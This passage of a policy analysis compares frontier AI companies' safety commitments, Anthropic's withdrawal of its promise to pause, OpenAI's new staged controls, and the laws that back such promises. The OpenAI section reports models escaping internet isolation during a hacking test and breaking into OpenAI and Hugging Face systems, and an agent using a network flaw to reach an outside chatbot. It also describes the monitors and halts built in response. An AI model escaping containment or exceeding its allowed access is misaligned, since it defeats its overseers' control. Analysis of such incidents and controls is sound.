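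- Google DeepMind, in its version of September 2025, promises to review the evidence for safety before it releases a model that reaches a "critical capability level", and before some large-scale internal uses.
- Meta, in its framework of February 2025, promises to stop developing a model if it rates the risk as critical, and to withhold one it rates as high-risk until it has reduced the danger.
- xAI, in its framework of August 2025, set numerical limits. For example, its models should answer fewer than one in 20 restricted questions about biological and chemical weapons.

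Meta's promise sounds the strictest, but it covers only models that would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe, and the company could argue that attackers had other means. xAI's limits are the easiest to check, though one of them would let a model lie in almost half the cases on a test of honesty and still pass. Each of the five companies decides for itself whether a model has exceeded its limits.

### The main changes since January 2025

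The last column shows the results of the test above. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which appears in one row, chooses some of the company's directors and has no financial stake in the company.

| Date and company | Old terms | New terms | Stated reason | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025, Anthropic | Less detailed thresholds for AI research and weapons | Two separate AI research thresholds, and a new one for helping states' weapons programmes | To show which abilities need stronger safeguards | Clarified |
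| April 2025, OpenAI | Persuasion is a tracked risk | Persuasion dropped; OpenAI may relax its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards | Other policies cover persuasion; a rival's release could change the overall risk | Weakened |
| May 2025, Anthropic | Security standard excludes only the most sophisticated state-backed insiders | Excludes all sophisticated insiders | Described as minor | Weakened |
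| September 2025, Google DeepMind | Less coverage of manipulation and loss of control | Adds harmful manipulation and models that resist shutdown | Lessons from earlier versions | Strengthened |
| February 2026, Anthropic | Pause if safeguards fall behind | Plans, goals and risk reports, with no unilateral promise to pause | Unclear thresholds, politics, and the difficulty of acting alone | Weakened, with more disclosure |
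| April 2026, Anthropic | Anthropic picks the outside reviewers of its risk reports | The trust must approve them, and can request a review | To formalise the trust's role | Strengthened |
| August to November 2026, OpenAI | Training environments that a model could escape through an internal service | Training cut off from the internet, automatic halts, and a review before each new stage of use | A model's break-in at another company | Strengthened |

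### Anthropic withdraws its promise to pause

From 2023, Anthropic promised to pause AI development if its models became dangerous faster than it could safeguard them. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the original policy, which said the company's safety levels "implicitly" required it to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models". *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research institute GovAI, describes the promise as covering both development and deployment.

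Anthropic's promise was always conditional. In a footnote to the October 2024 version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company wrote that it might lower its required safeguards if another developer crossed a capability threshold without equivalent ones. It said it would then publicly acknowledge the risk and press the US government to regulate.

On February 24, 2026, Anthropic replaced its Responsible Scaling Policy with version 3.0, which separates what Anthropic will do by itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic wrote of the industry recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally." The two sets of measures differ most for models that could dramatically speed up AI research. *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) recommends that developers of such models make a strong argument that not even a top-tier state could use or steal them to cause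 a catastrophe. Anthropic itself plans to attempt ambitious security research, keep and analyse logs of its critical development work, test its models' behaviour, and publish the results with outside review.

In a post announcing the change, Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons:

- The science of testing could not show clearly whether a model had crossed a threshold. Models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, but that did not prove they were dangerous, and longer laboratory studies finished only after more powerful models had come out.
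- The political climate had become "anti-regulatory", and the federal government had done little about AI safety.
- One company might be unable to meet the highest requirements. A report by RAND, a research organisation, had described security against the most capable states as "currently not possible".

Anthropic emphasized competition more when explaining its decision to ease its safety restrictions. The company told Business Insider that the decision reflected "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation, according to Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses*. An Anthropic executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

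A company can deal with the testing problem without giving up its promise to pause. Anthropic had already handled uncertain results by assuming the worst and adding safeguards, and it could have continued. The RAND finding is a more serious difficulty, because the old promise might have stopped the company's training for years. But the promise was meant for that situation, in which a model is too dangerous for any protection the company can build.

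The AI commentator Mowshowitz wrote in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely believe it broke its word. There is no public evidence that Anthropic trained a model when the old policy required a pause. Two weeks before rewriting the policy, it determined that its latest model, Claude Opus 4.6, had not crossed the relevant AI research threshold, though it admitted that crossing the threshold was becoming harder to rule out. Anthropic therefore appears to have kept its promise to pause and then removed it before it could apply. For people who had relied on the promise, this differs little from breaking it, because the promise was useful only if it was still in force when a pause was needed.

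The new policy did bring more disclosure, and Anthropic has met some of its public goals early. One goal was to build, by January 1, 2027, an internal system that could find as many ways past its biological and chemical weapons filters as the outside participants in its bug bounty programme. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records the goal as complete on October 6, 2026. But Anthropic set this goal and judged the result itself, and it describes such goals as nonbinding.

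### The threshold and the delay of November 2026

On November 10, 2026, Anthropic told investors that it had reached the point where AI doubles the pace of AI progress. According to the filing, quoted in Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026), Anthropic based this on the models it expected to build and its overall rate of progress, not on its current models. A day earlier, it had written that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". Zinner points out that both statements can be true, because the first is a forecast and the second is a judgement about a single model. The policy no longer required a pause, whether or not the threshold had been met.

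Eight days later a coalition organised by the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, published a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company". The signatories accused Anthropic of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first, and the organisers cited the February decision on pausing. The Next Web reported that signatories included the computer scientist Judea Pearl, the psychologist Steven Pinker and the physicist Max Tegmark. The organisers counted more than 1,000 signatures by November 24.

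A petition cannot establish how safe a company is, and this one singles out Anthropic, which disclosed more about its policy change than the law required. But Anthropic said in its own filing that it expected its models to speed up AI research dramatically, which supports part of the accusation.

*Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) quotes no direct reply to the statement but presents a November 30 essay by Dario Amodei as partly an answer to such critics. In that essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) defended a "race to the top", in which a leading company adopts good practices and its rivals copy them to attract staff and customers. He denied that this meant "rushing to build safe AI faster than others can build unsafe AI". He also conceded that leading gives a company more influence but speeds up the whole field.

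Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replied that Anthropic's idea of the top is "woefully inadequate", so running both races is not worth it. He added that, by Amodei's own account, a company can set an example from second place. This is a good objection to the claim that Anthropic must lead, but it doesn't settle whether rivals would be more careful without Anthropic.

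Amodei also announced that Anthropic had delayed the start of training on its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to protect the weights and improve the model's alignment. He called the delay "very substantial" in a race where American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart, according to Lotz's *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (2026). He said no incident had prompted it and that the company would extend it if necessary. Nolan reported that Anthropic was moving more than 100 employees to safety and security work, on top of dozens it had already moved. The company had also paused the general release of new advanced models, according to Eadicicco's *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (2026).

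Anthropic thus delayed training, nine months after it stopped promising to do so. This is good evidence that a company can act cautiously without a binding rule. But Anthropic chose when to start the delay and can choose when to end it, whereas its old promise required adequate safeguards before a pause could end. Amodei wrote only that he hoped to formalise the new steps "over time". One step Anthropic is testing is a 14-day wait before it uses a new frontier model in research on more capable ones. Amodei wants a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days for significantly more powerful models.

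### OpenAI tightens its rules after a break-in

OpenAI's changes began with a failure in July 2026. During an internal test of hacking ability, its models got around the controls meant to keep them off the internet and broke into parts of OpenAI's own research systems and those of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. The main model involved was a research system that OpenAI had no plans to release.

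On August 18, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* linked the company's slowdown to this incident and to early signs that its next model, Astra, might reach the Critical level for hacking. OpenAI had paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) on its newest release candidate for two weeks. It also held back its largest planned run, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026). Heath's *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (2026) reported that the company was moving resources towards safety.

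The slowdown came with new monitoring that required about 20 percent more computing, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*. There were also doubts about who would do the work, because the Financial Times reported that in July, the month of the break-in, OpenAI had disbanded the team that assessed catastrophic risks. OpenAI disputed this and said the team remained, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*.

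On September 1, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed Astra's Critical rating, which made the model a real test of the company's framework. OpenAI had slowed down and added protections, and it released Astra about three weeks after announcing the slowdown. These steps are consistent with keeping its promise, but the framework sets no standard for how much protection is enough. An internal safety group makes recommendations, which OpenAI's leaders can reject, and a board committee oversees the decision.

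A smaller escape followed on September 20, when an AI agent in training used a flaw in its network settings to send questions to an outside chatbot. According to OpenAI's account, as reported in the Japanese news article *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (日本時事新聞, 2026), the monitoring system detected the activity within 15 minutes and a person began checking three minutes later, but OpenAI took two and a half hours to stop the job. The company then paused training and testing of its most capable models until October 1 and added two independent barriers.

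On November 18 the company brought its new rules together in OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*. It divides a model's life into three stages, with a safety review before each move:

1. Research: the model trains without internet access. OpenAI relies on isolation and monitoring because it does not yet trust training alone to make a model behave.
2. Internal use: employees use the model for real work, where it can reach the internet, internal messages and OpenAI's source code. The company relies more on the model's alignment, on filters and on monitoring.
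3. Public release: OpenAI adds more tests and investigates misuse afterwards. Outside testers also examine the most capable models.

If the evidence for safety falls short, OpenAI may stop training or withhold a model. A central system can also halt a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order. Another new control automatically stops research jobs if the monitors detect that a model has reached the internet. That control may matter more, because in September most of the delay came before anyone gave the order.

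These rules are more specific than OpenAI's earlier ones, and some are easy to test. The standard of evidence is less settled. In September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. But it called full safety cases, the detailed arguments that aviation and nuclear operators use, an "aspirational north star".

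### Did the political reversal weaken the promises?

The argument that politics weakened company promises has four steps:

1. Companies made costly promises because they expected governments to regulate soon.
2. Trump's return ended that expectation.
3. Rivals did not accept the same limits, so a company that kept its promise would fall behind.
4. Nobody could force the company to keep it, so the company gave it up.

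Anthropic's history fits the claim about expected regulation. It published its first safety policy in September 2023, two months after the first White House commitments and a month before Biden's executive order. It later explained that it had hoped governments would help with the hardest protections by the time models needed them. But Meta and xAI published their first frameworks in February 2025 (xAI's was a draft), weeks after Trump revoked Biden's order. They were meeting the deadline set at the Seoul summit and are unlikely to have expected new federal rules.

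The expectation of government regulation faded in Washington, and Anthropic named the political climate as a reason for rewriting its safety policy. Governments elsewhere were starting to regulate. The EU published its code of practice for AI developers in July 2025, California passed SB 53 in September and New York passed the RAISE Act in December. Anthropic counted these as successes for its policy, but it still lacked a government that would bind its rivals and help protect model weights from foreign states.

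The claim about rivals is only partly right. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar frameworks within months of Anthropic, but both later made some of their promises depend on what others did. Google DeepMind wrote in February 2025 that its adoption of the framework's protocols might depend on whether other companies adopted similar ones, and OpenAI added its own clause that April. Anthropic's footnote about rivals predates both clauses and Trump's election victory in November 2024. When Anthropic dropped the pause, it argued that careless developers could set the pace if careful ones stopped, but admitted that "this situation has not yet arisen".

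Anthropic could change course because nobody could force it to keep its promise, but that doesn't explain why it wanted to. OpenAI was just as free to loosen its rules in 2026, but it tightened them.

The dates also count against a purely political explanation. Anthropic carried out one of its most demanding promises, the ASL-3 safeguards, in May 2025, four months after Trump repealed Biden's AI order. It dropped its pause commitment 13 months after the repeal, on the same day as Hegseth's ultimatum to Amodei. But at least one goal in the company's new roadmap was already dated February 19, so the ultimatum is unlikely to have caused the change.

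Competition is the best rival explanation because Anthropic itself gave it as a reason. The evidence that revenue was the motive is weaker. A long pause would have cost the company a great deal, but it kept its existing filters, which also inconvenience customers. Anthropic listed on the stock market nine months after the rewrite. A company that plans to sell shares has an obvious reason to remove a promise that could halt its main product, but no public document shows that this was Anthropic's motive. When Anthropic announced the training delay 11 days after the listing, its shares rose about 7 percent. One day's trading is weak evidence, but investors did not obviously punish the company for the delay.

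Politics and competition are hard to separate, because a pause would have hurt any one developer much less if a federal rule had applied to all of them. The political reversal most plausibly weakened Anthropic's promise indirectly, by leaving the company to compete without such a rule. The reversal does not explain OpenAI's stricter controls, which followed a break-in. Semafor reported in February that the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had recently suggested that no company could slow down without regulators. OpenAI slowed down on its own within six months and Anthropic within ten, though only for weeks at a time.

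OpenAI has now also promised, in a policy document, to build voluntary standards with other developers "with or without government support". If companies mean such promises, a future political reversal should affect them less, but rivals could still undercut them.

### What holds a promise in place

California's SB 53 has been the main American legal backing for company safety commitments since January 2026. Large frontier developers must publish a safety framework and follow it, and the attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation. Developers must also report critical safety incidents, such as unauthorised access to model weights (Schmidt, *Trump's Executive Order Signals Federal Disruption for New State AI Laws*). New York's RAISE Act will add similar duties in January 2027, with penalties of up to $3 million for repeat violations.

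Neither law stops a company from rewriting its framework. California's SB 53 requires the company to publish any material change, with its reasons, within 30 days of making it. Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause less than eight weeks after the law took effect.

Companies can also keep their most ambitious promises out of the documents the laws cover. Anthropic addresses legal requirements in a separate Frontier Compliance Framework. In May, OpenAI (2026) published its *Frontier Governance Framework* to show how its practices fit California's SB 53 and the EU code. That document leaves internal practices that go beyond the law to the voluntary Preparedness Framework. Separate documents are practical because the laws define catastrophic risk in their own ways. But a company may face no penalty under SB 53 for breaking a promise that appears only in its voluntary framework, unless it also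 misleads the public about it.

The EU code goes further than the state laws. Companies that sign its safety chapter agree to continue developing a model only if they judge its risks acceptable, which is a kind of promise to pause. They set their own criteria for acceptable risk, but must explain them to the EU's AI Office. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine developers up to 3 percent of worldwide revenue for breaking the underlying AI Act. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google signed the whole code, and xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta refused to sign, though the Act still applies to it.

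Securities law punishes companies that mislead investors, so it makes them careful about what they claim, though it does not require them to be safe. Anthropic first told investors that it "may imminently meet" its AI research threshold, then amended the filing to say that it had done so. Without a planned share sale, it might have stayed vague about this for longer.

Outside reviewers can check whether a company's account is true. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, has reviewed Anthropic's risk reports. METR and the research group Redwood Research have also each published an investigation of the Hugging Face break-in. In October 2026, METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of its models causing a catastrophe through misalignment was low as of July, but said this was mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause one. Its *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes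 settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report* called the company's evidence "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published in November, estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. It also concluded that the company's August report had understated the acceleration. Five days later Anthropic told investors it had met its threshold, although its earlier filing shows that it was already close to that decision. The company redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying the evidence could help other developers speed up. Reviewers that depend on a company for access cannot force it to act, although their findings can embarrass it.

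Employees have more influence than their formal powers give them, because frontier companies compete for a small number of researchers. Amodei wrote that he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices attracted them, and that those companies then take more interest in the practices. Anthropic can face the same pressure. Jacob Coxon, who resigned over safety concerns, spoke at a protest of more than 100 people outside its headquarters on the day of its listing. It is impossible to tell how much such departures contributed to the training delay. They also weaken internal pressure for safety, because the people most likely to object are the ones who leave.

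### One promise under each kind of backing

Suppose a publicly traded developer with $10 billion in annual revenue promises that once a model can double the pace of AI progress, the company will pause training until it can protect the weights from a foreign state. In March 2027 a model reaches that point. A rival is two months behind, and the company's executives want to keep training.

If the promise to pause appears only in a voluntary framework, the company can delete it the same day. Anthropic announced version 3.0 of its framework on the day it took effect. The September accord would not prevent this, because it contains no promise to pause. If the promise is in the company's California framework, the company can change the framework first and publish its reasons within 30 days. If it ignored the promise instead, one maximum penalty of $1 million would equal about 53 minutes of its revenue.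 The maximum EU fine would be $300 million, large enough to affect the decision, but the Commission would first have to investigate and prove a violation.

| Backing | Who can change the promise | How fast | Cost of changing it openly | Cost of ignoring it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary framework | The company | The same day | Criticism | Criticism, if anyone finds out |
| SB 53 | The company | The same day, with reasons published within 30 days | Criticism | Up to $1 million per violation |
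| RAISE Act | The company | Much as in California | Criticism | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million for repeat violations |
| EU code | The company, which must justify the change to the AI Office | Probably weeks | Closer scrutiny | Up to 3 percent of worldwide revenue, if it also breaks the AI Act |
| Securities law | The company | As soon as it corrects its public statements | A possible fall in the share price | Lawsuits, if it misled investors |
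| Review by METR | The company | The same day | A critical report | A critical report, if METR has access |
| Staff pressure | The company | The same day | Resignations | Resignations and reports to regulators |

Whatever backs the promise, the company can change it. Only a law that set the threshold and required the pause would remove that power, and neither state law does this. As a smaller reform, California could require companies to give notice 30 days before weakening their frameworks, instead of an explanation up to 30 days afterwards. The executives in this example could then still drop their promise, but they would have to pause for a month first.
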